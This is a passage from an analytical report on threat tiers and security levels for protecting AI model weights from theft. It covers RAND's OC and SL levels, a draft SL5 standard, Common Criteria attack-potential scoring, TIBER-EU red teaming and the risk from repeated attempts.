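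Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, so the scheme allows 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 different profiles.

Zhang uses two invented attackers to argue for profiles. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and rented servers, who want to be paid within a week. "Moderately capable" would describe both, but a developer should test a model differently for each. To represent the researcher, it might recruit people with doctorates and see whether the model helps them plan. For the criminals, it might check whether the model supplies the knowledge they lack about a target.

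Filling in a profile takes judgement that the table doesn't show. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products, which sounds like the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but scores the researcher one tier higher, the tier for people who run their own models. The time tiers rest partly on figures from Mandiant, a security firm, for how long intruders had been inside a network before anyone detected them, with a median of 14 days in 2025. Those times depend on the victim's alertness as well as the attacker's patience. Zhang admits that they leave out preparation and treats them as rough proxies.

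### Two attackers in four schemes

Suppose two attackers want to steal data from the same company. One is a ransomware group of twelve experienced hackers with defined roles, their own servers, $800,000 and four months. They write their own tools but have only used published flaws. The other is a lone expert with a laptop, $3,000 and six weeks, who can find zero-days. Both would risk prison, and both use AI only through ordinary chatbots.

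| Scheme | Ransomware group | Lone expert | Who ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | OC3 | OC2, unless the expert can match a team of ten | The group |
| Defense Science Board | Tier II | Tier III | The expert |
| Sandia matrix (Level 1 is strongest) | Level 5 | Level 6 | The group |
| Zhang's profile | Ahead on organisation, infrastructure and money | Ahead on domain knowledge | Neither |

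The Sandia placings also depend on assuming that both attackers have medium stealth, medium cyber knowledge and little skill in physical attacks, and that only the group can get limited inside access. On those assumptions, the group matches five of the seven entries for Level 5, and the expert matches six of the seven for Level 6. Level 6 would still be the expert's closest match if we rated their cyber knowledge as high, though that would break Sandia's rule.

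Under the Defense Science Board's ranking, the twelve hackers would overtake the expert if they discovered a single zero-day, because they would then fit the description of Tier IV, an organised and well-funded team that finds new flaws.

The right ranking for the company depends on its weak points. If it repairs known flaws promptly and its staff are hard to fool, the expert is probably the greater danger. If thousands of its employees reuse passwords, the group has the people and time to exploit that and may never need a zero-day.

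### Does one number hide too much?

Critics of ladders can point to this pair as evidence that a single number hides different strengths. Under Zhang's scheme, one attacker is clearly stronger than another only if it scores at least as high on all six attributes and higher on at least one. Neither attacker here meets that condition, so ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give skill relative to money, and the answer will vary with the target.

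Adding up the tier numbers doesn't avoid that decision. The group might score 1, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 18, and the expert 1, 5, 1, 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 14. These totals treat a step up in funding as equal to the step from skilled to masterly, which nobody has shown. If domain knowledge counted more than five times as much as each of the other attributes, the expert would have the higher total. Mateski and colleagues quote a similar warning from Andrew Jaquith, a security professional, that subjective scores turned into numbers still function as ratings.

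Still, a company can't build 12,500 separate defences. It has one set of servers and staff, and the same protections have to work against every attacker. Mateski and colleagues consider a short list of levels an advantage in many cases, because the analyst only has to find the closest one. A cautious company could instead take the highest score on each attribute among the attackers it expects, and prepare for a group of twelve with the expert's skill. That would cover both the group and the expert, but the company might pay to defend against a combination of strengths that no real attacker has.

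Whether a profile or a level is better probably depends on the job. A developer testing a model for misuse needs a profile to decide whom to recruit and how much time and money to give them. A regulator or customer who wants to state how much protection is enough needs a level, preferably with the profile behind it written down so that others can check that the two match.

### What if strong attackers lend their tools?

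The group would become the combined attacker if it hired the expert or bought one of the expert's zero-days. States can share their abilities on a larger scale. The Defense Science Board warned that a state might use private groups as proxies, giving middle-tier organisations access to higher-tier capabilities and blurring the Board's distinctions between its tiers. Low-tier attackers can also use sophisticated tools that others developed and exposed. When the Board wrote, ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000.

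*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a widening gap between what people understand and what they can do. Breaking into a network once took skill. Then "script kiddies" did it with other people's programs, and AI is now widening the gap faster. A scheme that scores only what attackers know will underrate those who rely on tools they don't understand. Sandia's matrix has this problem because its knowledge score excludes skill from outside the group.

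Rating the operation instead of the group solves part of the problem. Under RAND's approach, a gang that attacks with a state's zero-days and protection belongs at the level of the combined effort. States are also limited in what they can lend. A state that hands over a rare tool risks exposing it, and it can't hand over a spy inside a supplier, or years of tampering with the supplier's products, the way it can hand over software.

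Tools also become easier to prepare for as they spread. One reader commented on Schneier's essay that a defence that stops one script kiddie will stop them all. This is true only if they use the same tools in much the same way. If they do, the formula for repeated independent attempts overstates the danger, because when an attack doesn't work, copies of it won't work either.

A company has to choose its defence before an attack, when it may know which gangs rob firms like it but not which of them have government backing. If a likely attacker could plausibly have that backing, the company should probably prepare for at least one tier above what the gang could manage alone.

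### Do only two tiers matter?

Mickens (2014), a researcher then at Microsoft, dismisses most of these distinctions in his comic essay *This World of Ours*. He argues that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password and some care with strange emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. If it can't read your messages, he jokes, it will replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. His serious complaint is that researchers invent villains with fantastic but oddly limited powers, while ordinary people still have no easy way to make strong passwords they can remember.

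Mickens's advice is reasonable for a private person, but his own table of threats has three rows, with organised criminals between a vengeful ex-partner and Mossad. He recommends more caution against the criminals than against the ex-partner.

Organisations have much more trouble with "not-Mossad". The Defense Science Board reported on exercises in which small Pentagon teams played the attacker, with little time and tools anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that the exercise had to restart without them. The Pentagon has far more money than almost any company, yet it was losing to methods from the bottom of the Board's scale.

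Mickens and the Defense Science Board agree more about the top of the scale. The Board concluded that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks, and that protecting every military system against them was neither feasible nor affordable. But it proposed isolating a small part of the armed forces, for instance 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds, and protecting that part to a much higher standard. An AI developer could treat its model weights the same way.

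Mossad, like other state agencies, has to ration its effort, so a strong password will stop some of its attempts. Mickens's two tiers are enough for someone choosing an email password, but a company deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on vetting staff or isolating servers needs to know which attackers each measure would stop, and many of those attackers fall between his two tiers.

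## How is a level of defence derived from a tier?

A tier describes an attacker, but a company has to decide which locks, software and staff rules to pay for. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) derives levels of defence from attacker tiers in four steps. It defines the five OC levels, lists the routes by which someone could steal model weights, uses expert judgments of how feasible each route is at each OC level, and sorts countermeasures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND intends each security level to stop operations at the OC level with the same number.

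### From interviews to scores

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 18 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, six were prominent in the security industry, six were national security officials and two specialised in insider threats. The judgements about what states can do therefore probably depend heavily on a few people.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The categories are running code on the company's machines, stealing login credentials, breaking the system that checks them, bypassing that system, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, tapping isolated equipment, getting into the building, corrupting a supplier and recruiting an employee. RAND usually included a vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It made exceptions for some new AI attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few state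 techniques that had left no public evidence but that several experts vouched for.

The experts then estimated how likely an operation at each OC level was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND showed the experts draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops to debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded any opinion that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a tier couldn't do something its members had already done.

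The scores help determine the security level at which each countermeasure first appears. This is the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector the countermeasure blocks. Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: known flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Score: side-channel attack (reading signals that equipment leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
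| Number of the 38 vectors scoring above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

The list grows most at OC3, which adds 14 vectors, including bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive machines. Nine vectors score 1 through OC3 and pass the threshold only at OC4 or OC5. RAND counts eight in its text, perhaps because it leaves out military takeover, the only vector that still scores 1 at OC4.

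Military takeover also shows why RAND couldn't apply the rule mechanically. Military takeover scores 2 at OC5, so under the rule SL5 should include a defence against an army, which no private company can provide. RAND used the rule as a starting point, then considered how the measures work together and where one should back up another, and revised the lists over several rounds with the experts.

### What does a score assume?

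RAND told the experts to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only the security any firm can easily get, roughly SL1. If an attack vector consisted of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed the company had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained.

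A score is therefore the chance of making progress, which can be much higher than the chance of stealing anything. Amateurs score 3 on known flaws, tricking employees and exposed passwords, so each of these has a 40–60% chance of getting an amateur further into a company with SL1 security. Yet RAND defines SL1 as a system that can "likely thwart" amateurs. Both can be true only if most amateurs who get in cannot reach the weights. Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks would also be a mistake, because each score already accounts for whether the attacker could carry out the earlier steps.

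Where a tier contains different kinds of attacker, its score for each attack describes the kind that is best at it. OC3 scores 4 on finding individual zero-days, which presumably reflects the crime syndicate, and 3 on direct physical access, where an employee has the advantage. Few real attackers would be good at both, so the OC3 scores taken together describe someone stronger than most members of the tier. A note under the scores instead describes them as the chances of "a single arbitrary actor" in the tier, which would be lower wherever members vary in ability.

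The scale is also coarse at the bottom. A lone hacker's chance of an armed break-in is surely close to zero, but it gets the same score as an attack that works 19% of the time. A company that follows the rule can leave out defences against both, although the second attack would probably succeed within a few attempts.

### Two attacks, from score to countermeasure

The first row of the table covers flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the machine's owner hasn't patched. The SamSam ransomware of 2015–2018 got in through flaws that researchers had identified in 2010–2012. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the patch came out.

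Even amateurs score 3 here, so the countermeasure first appears at SL1, which calls for "moderately frequent" software updates. SL2 calls for frequent updates and SL3 for very frequent ones. SL4 also reduces the software an attacker could target, for example by giving staff machines as limited as a Chromebook. The score determines only where a defence first appears, and the experts judge how much stronger it should get at each later level.

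In a side-channel attack, someone with the right equipment can sometimes work out the data inside a computer from its faint radio signals, power use or response times, even if the software has no flaws. US security agencies call the radio version, and the defences against it, TEMPEST. OC1 to OC3 score 1 on side-channel attacks, so a company at SL3 can ignore them. OC4 scores 2, so SL4 protects the stored weights against the simplest TEMPEST attacks. SL5 adds deliberate noise and delays, and makes the model take the same time over every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from the timing.

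Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for SL5 that turns such goals into specifications. It would put the machines that process the weights in shielded cabinets that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The team hasn't settled whether the full 100 decibels is necessary.

### What do the five levels add?

RAND describes a benchmark system for each level, with the measures it estimates to be the minimum. It offers the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard that a company can pass or fail.

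**SL1** consists mostly of features that come with modern commercial products. Staff log in with a password and a second step, the company limits and records access to sensitive files, and new employees get basic security training. RAND advises companies at this level against building their own security tools, because doing so is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

**SL2** requires good industry practice everywhere, since one neglected system can make the other defences useless. The company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and staff use physical security keys for sensitive actions. The company also hires outsiders to test its defences and pays people who report flaws.

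**SL3** assumes that the attacker may be an employee or know of an unpublished flaw. The company keeps the weights on dedicated machines and searches the premises for hidden devices. It also sets traps for intruders and gives an elite outside team its designs and code to help them carry out a test attack.

At **SL4**, the company no longer relies on software at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and the chip itself protects the weights while processing them (confidential computing). The company also checks who its investors are, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and has staff who can find zero-days.

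**SL5** requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model. Nobody may approach the machines unsupervised. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if this prolongs the outage. Software and hardware must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number has to rise with the attacker's skill because a more skilled attacker is more likely to get through each layer. If an attacker gets through any one layer 80% of the time, two layers stop only 36% of attempts (1 − 0.8²), four stop 59% and eight stop 83%. This calculation fails if the layers aren't independent. For example, if a corrupt administrator controlled five of the eight, the other three would stop only 49%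 of attempts.

### A weaker promise at the top

RAND defines SL1 through SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" all or most operations at the matching OC level, but it defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. A company with SL5 can therefore make a reasonable case that it would stop most OC5 operations, but it can't be as confident of this as a company with SL4 can be about OC4 operations. SL5 is still stronger than SL4 against any given attacker, because it includes all of SL4's measures and more.

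RAND had good reason to be cautious, since it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

People tend to drop the caution when they repeat the definition. Elsewhere in its report, RAND describes SL5 as a system that is "protected from" such operations. Thiergart and colleagues write that it "could plausibly thwart" them, leaving out "be claimed" and "most". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the goal of the same project as security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states. A regulator who wants to require SL5 should specify which of these claims the developer has to support, since "capable of withstanding" is much stronger than the original definition.

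### Levels for protecting ideas

The 2024 levels suit a large file on a few servers. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted them to algorithmic insights, which researchers carry in their heads and discuss informally. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who sent in their answers, and listed 44 attack vectors. By their count, 38 come from the earlier report and six are new: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak what it knows. But the two lists don't match item for item. The later one has no separate entry for password cracking, and its entry for seduction isn't among the six new ones.

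The experts gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could reduce the risk. The team combined the ratings, converted them to a five-point scale, and calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences. If an attack looked easy for OC3 and the measures planned for the third level looked weak against it, the gap suggested that the level needed strengthening. A gap in the other direction suggested that its requirements were too strict.

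A score of 5 probably means something different in the two reports. If every expert answers yes to an attack that would work 30% of the time, the share of yes votes is 100%, which would presumably convert to a 5. The same attack would score 2 on the 2024 scale. The panel also included only one specialist each in supply chains, radio attacks and AI research.

The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add to the security levels for weights. ISL1 adds only a few measures, such as monitoring software on important computers. ISL2 asks teams to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and ISL3 formalises this with compartments that have code names and lists of authorised people. At ISL4, the company plants false information to trace leaks, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and may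 include living quarters on site.

### Turning SL5 into a standard

RAND's benchmark for SL5 is a list of goals, many of which called for measures nobody had built when the report came out. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026 so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, so companies already using the catalogue can see what is new.

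In the draft design, the whole SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which house the machines that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in the enclaves. Researchers and AI models run experiments elsewhere on the network and send requests to the enclaves.

The last line of defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Stealing a model takes at least as long as its size divided by the permitted rate. A hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to leave at 1 megabyte per second. To make the theft take a year, the company would have to cut the rate to about 63 kilobytes per second, which is roughly 10,000 words of plain text a second. That is ample for a few people reading answers but might be tight for thousands of AI agents doing research. The draft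 suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, which is valuable against attackers who may know tricks that the defenders don't. But it depends on the model being far larger than the answers people need from it, and a thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues leave the actual rate for later. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

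The draft avoids one of the problems that made SL5 look impossible. RAND wanted SL5 systems to be able to serve customers over the internet, and called for research into special hardware to do it. Thiergart and colleagues instead design mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally, to automate its own AI research. This makes complete isolation much more practical, but a company that wanted to sell access to the same model would still need a way to serve customers from an SL5 system.

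Isolation also creates difficulties. The designers don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with two encryption devices from different makers in a row. If no one can, a company training one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives. New training data also has to come from outside and could contain material designed to corrupt the model. The draft requires screening, but the designers concede that current methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

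Most developers are probably a long way from SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting model weights, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The companies don't publish their levels, so this is only one person's estimate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

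### Where did the experts disagree?

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted the level slightly higher and others slightly lower. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what is possible. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, including the strongest states, in which case SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money. Others held that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would mean SL5 can't do what it is for.

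The experts' agreement also varied by type of attack. They gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about spying, physical break-ins and suppliers. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. When asked about attacks specific to AI, most said they didn't know.

These disagreements matter for the levels because many scores are close to the threshold. Eight vectors first score above 1 at OC4, and five of them score exactly 2: side-channel attacks, planted backdoors, reconstructing a model from its answers, breaking into protected hardware, and armed break-ins. If the experts had settled on scores one point lower for these five, the matching defences would have moved from SL4 to SL5 under the rule. A company aiming for SL4 could then have left out the shielding. The list of measures at SL4 is therefore less certain than the lists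 at SL1 and SL2, where the experts agreed more.

The experts often accepted the same list of measures but disagreed about which ones provided the most protection, so it is risky for a company to adopt half of a level and assume it has most of the benefit. Many experts did independently agree on the importance of two measures. One is well-built basic infrastructure, which makes every other measure easier to apply. The other is confidential computing, which RAND in 2024 considered feasible soon but not yet ready for use.

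The 2026 panel split partly by profession. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks the others haven't seen, or they may be used to employers who can afford to protect everything. The public evidence doesn't show which. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, on the most disruptive measures, those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was expensive and that strong attackers made it necessary. They disagreed about whether a particular company's ideas were worth that much disruption.

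## How can anyone check that a defence holds against its tier?

A company can install every measure on RAND's list for SL3 and still not know whether a crime syndicate could steal its model. RAND says that judging which real systems meet a given level is challenging and even controversial. To check a system, somebody has to attack it or work out how hard an attack would be.

### Adding up the difficulty of an attack

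The most developed numerical method comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and encryption devices. An evaluator lists ways to attack the product and scores each one for the effort it takes, called its attack potential. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), by the CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, sets out the points.

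| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 3 more for each extra month until the fourth (13), 15 for five months, 17 for six and 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
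| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Manufacturers share "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. An "easy" opportunity means less than a day's access and fewer than ten copies of the product. If an attack needs more access than anyone could get, such as two weeks alone with a machine that guards check regularly, the evaluator treats it as impossible in that setting.

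Suppose an AI developer keeps the key to its encrypted model weights in a tamper-resistant box. An evaluator discovers that the box's power use varies slightly with the key, so someone who measures it can work out the key. Developing the attack takes an expert two months, with specialised measuring equipment and design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. Carrying it out takes a few hours with access to the developer's box. A year later, someone publishes the method along with software that automates most of the attack.

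| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **21** | **9** |

The evaluator compares the total with fixed thresholds. The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and a product fails a level if any successful attack scores below the threshold for that level.

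| Score of the easiest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Strictest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

With a score of 21, the box can pass VAN.4 but not VAN.5. After publication it fails every level, even though the box itself hasn't changed, so a certificate needs a date. When a certified product becomes part of a larger one, CCMB tells evaluators to re-examine old flaws if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

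The result also depends on judgement, because evaluators often estimate figures such as the attack time without carrying out the whole attack. If the evaluator had estimated four months for the original attack instead of two, the score would have been 27 and the box would have passed VAN.5. CCMB says the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

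Adding the points assumes that one strength can make up for another. This is often true, since an expert may need less time than a beginner. But an attack that takes a layman more than six months, with public information and ordinary equipment, scores 19, and so does one that takes experts in several fields a single day, using a secret that only a few people know. The developer would want to prepare for these differently, because any patient amateur could try the slow attack, while the quick one probably needs an insider's help.

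### How far up the scale do the points reach?

Product certificates often use a different scale, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. According to a table in the CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), EAL4 requires only VAN.3. An attack that takes one expert a month with specialised equipment scores 14, so a product vulnerable to it could still get an EAL4 certificate. That expert may not be far above RAND's OC2, a single capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000.

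Even VAN.5 covers only attackers much weaker than those in RAND's top tiers. An attack that takes experts in several fields more than six months scores at least 27, and an attack with that score does not count against the product at any level. RAND's OC4 team has a hundred experienced people and a year, so a product can pass VAN.5 and still be vulnerable to an attack that an OC4 team could easily carry out.

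Evaluators may not notice such an attack. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's certification scheme, says that people typically don't recognise flaws that take very high attack potential to exploit. Evaluators therefore have to report leftover flaws only in the category just above the one they are testing for.

The scoring also combines the effort of finding a flaw with the effort of exploiting it, which matter differently to a state. Finding a flaw may take months, but a state has to do it only once and can then use the flaw against many targets. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, compares the general method with a version for smart cards that scores finding and exploiting separately. For a developer worried about states, the score for exploiting probably matters most, because a state may have found the flaw years ago.

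Finally, the method evaluates a product, but a company's security depends on much more than its products. CCMB warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may together justify a lower rating because one can make another easier to exploit. A product's good rating also doesn't help if an administrator who can use the key takes a bribe.

### What happens when a company hires attackers?

Red teaming tests the whole organisation, including its staff. The company hires skilled people to attack it, and in threat-led red teaming they imitate a particular kind of adversary. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run threat-led tests on banks and other financial firms. EU law requires significant institutions to undergo these tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

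A test begins with four to six weeks of research, in which an outside intelligence firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords or revealing posts by employees. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, most of them based on the aims and methods of real attackers. One may use methods that the researchers expect but nobody has seen yet.

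The red team then has at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags, inside the bank's live systems. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, and it doesn't include the security staff, so the test also measures whether they notice an attack and how they respond.

If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about its network. The ECB allows this because real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the legal and ethical limits on testers. The information should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained. The bank shouldn't hand over a flag directly or switch off its security controls.

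A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result. The testers and the security staff each write a report, then go through the attack together to see what the staff missed. This is sensible for a bank that wants to improve, but completing the test is not evidence that the bank can stop any particular attacker. To judge that, an outsider would have to see the findings, which the bank keeps secret for good reason.

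An AI developer could use the same approach to test itself against OC3. Suppose it hires a team of five to imitate a crime syndicate. The team spends eight weeks trying to get in and fails. The developer then gives the team an ordinary employee's login, and they reach the model weights three weeks later.

The testers' failure in the first eight weeks is mildly reassuring, but five people working for eight weeks put in only 0.8 person-years, while a syndicate of ten working for six months would put in five. The testers may also have failed because they ran out of time, or because they couldn't legally do what a syndicate would have done next. For example, if they weren't allowed to threaten an engineer, they didn't test whether threats would work.

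The three weeks after the leg-up show that a gang that bribes an employee or steals a login could probably take the weights, so the developer shouldn't claim to meet SL3. It wouldn't have learned this if the test had stopped when the testers failed to get in.

A test that breaks the defence is generally stronger evidence than one that fails to. If testers weaker than the stated tier get in without being given an advantage, the defence is unlikely to stop most attackers of that tier. If they fail, the defence may be strong or they may have missed something. Even a defence that lets through half of such attacks would pass a single test half the time.

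### How good does a defence have to be against repeated attempts?

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that at least one of *n* independent operations succeeds when each has a chance *p* of success. It also shows how low *p* has to be for the defence to hold.

Four states that each try once a year for five years would make 20 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The weights would therefore probably be stolen within five years, even though most people would say that a defence which stops 95% of operations can "likely thwart" them, as RAND's definitions require.

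To keep the chance that at least one of 20 operations succeeds below 10%, the developer has to keep each operation's chance of success, *p*, below about 0.5%. This limit comes from solving 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.1, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/20). A defence that stops 95% of operations lets through about ten times as many as this limit allows.

| Number of operations | Total risk if *p* = 5% | Total risk if *p* = 1% | *p* needed to keep the total risk to 10% |
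|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | About 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | About 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | About 0.1% |

A rating should include the number of operations or the period it covers. A defence that stops 99% of OC3 operations leaves an 18% risk that at least one succeeds against a company that expects 20 of them, and a 63% risk for a company that expects 100.

Nobody could establish such low probabilities by red teaming alone. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than 5%, testers would have to fail in all of 59 independent attacks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For 0.5%, they would need 598 consecutive failures. At three scenarios every three years, 598 attacks would take about 600 years, and the testers would have to be as good as the real attackers throughout.

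### When are the attempts not independent?

The formula gives the wrong answer if the operations depend on each other, and that answer can be too high or too low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden flaw that lets half of all attacks through, and a 90% chance that it has no flaw and stops every attack. Each attack then has a 5% chance of success, so the formula gives a 64% chance that at least one of 20 succeeds. The actual chance is only about 10%, because a system without the flaw stops them all.

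The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. If a group's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%. Applying the formula to the first attempt's 1% would give just under 10%. A company that notices the first attempt and fixes the weaknesses it exposed, however, may face much less risk from the second.

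The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can't exceed the sum of the attempts' separate chances, whether or not the attempts are independent. If each of 20 operations has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 10%, even if the attackers share tools. But it is hard to know that the chance is 0.5% for every operation, including later ones by attackers who have learned from earlier ones.

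### Why is it so hard to test against the top tiers?

For amateurs and ordinary criminals, a company can at least compare its tests with plenty of real attacks. It has far fewer at OC4 and especially at OC5. Even the most advanced states run OC5 operations infrequently and keep them secret.

A lack of known break-ins isn't very reassuring either. According to RAND, most campaigns by the most persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has broken in, and a 20% chance that the developer would have noticed a break-in. If it has noticed nothing, it should lower its estimate only to 44%. RAND concludes that anyone who relies only on detected operations will systematically underestimate how common and feasible advanced attacks are.

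Private testers also can't match a state's resources. A five-person red team working the 12-week minimum puts in 1.2 person-years, compared with 100 for a full OC4 operation and about 3,000 for an OC5 operation that lasts three years. More money would help, but it wouldn't buy decades of secret access to suppliers, or the right to tap telephone lines and imprison people's relatives. RAND also expects capable states to have methods that outside experts don't know about, which testers therefore can't imitate.

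A friendly state could supply the testers. RAND thinks developers will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5 anyway. An intelligence agency would imitate an OC5 attacker far better than any company could, but it would have good reason not to use its best techniques, since everyone who watched the test would learn about them. The developer might then withstand a weaker attack than the one it fears and not be told how much weaker it was.

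This makes the disagreement among RAND's experts about SL4 and SL5 hard to settle. If a developer with SL5 defences saw no break-in for ten years, the optimists could credit the defences, while the pessimists could suspect an undetected intruder.

### What can a developer do instead?

The best way to check a defence is to test the parts that can be tested, review the design of the rest, and write down every assumption that connects them. For instance, the draft SL5 standard includes a hardware limit on outgoing data, which stretched the theft of a model to 23 days in the earlier example. The delay is the same for a state as for an amateur, provided the limit works and the data has no other way out.

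Reviewers can check much of that without imitating a state attacker. They can trace every cable that leaves the machines, examine the circuit that sets the limit, and ask who can change it. For VAN.4 and VAN.5, CCMB requires evaluators to plan this kind of search in advance, specifying which design documents they will examine and which weaknesses they will look for, such as mishandling of malformed data at each interface. Planning makes them less likely to miss a part of the system just because it didn't look suspicious.

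Even if a red team can't imitate how a state would break in, it can still test the defences that the state would face once inside. The developer can give the team control of a machine behind the outer defences and ask it to copy out a dummy file as large as the model. If the team fails even with this head start, the result is relevant to much stronger attackers, because a state's greatest advantage over the testers is in getting in. At SL4, RAND calls for people and automated tools to attempt to steal the weights, and for a security team experienced in dealing with intelligence agencies.

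The assumptions then have to cover what is left. The developer might assume that nobody tampered with the limiting circuit before delivery, that no two administrators are working together, and that a thief can't compress the weights to less than a quarter of their size. With fourfold compression, the theft would take just under six days, so the developer would also have to assume that its staff would notice within that time. An outsider who doubts one of these assumptions can name it, and the developer can look for better evidence for it.

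Assumptions can fail when someone changes the system. CCMB gives the example of an evaluator who dismisses a flaw because an operating system service is switched off. If the product later becomes part of a larger system where the service is on, the evaluator has to reconsider the flaw.

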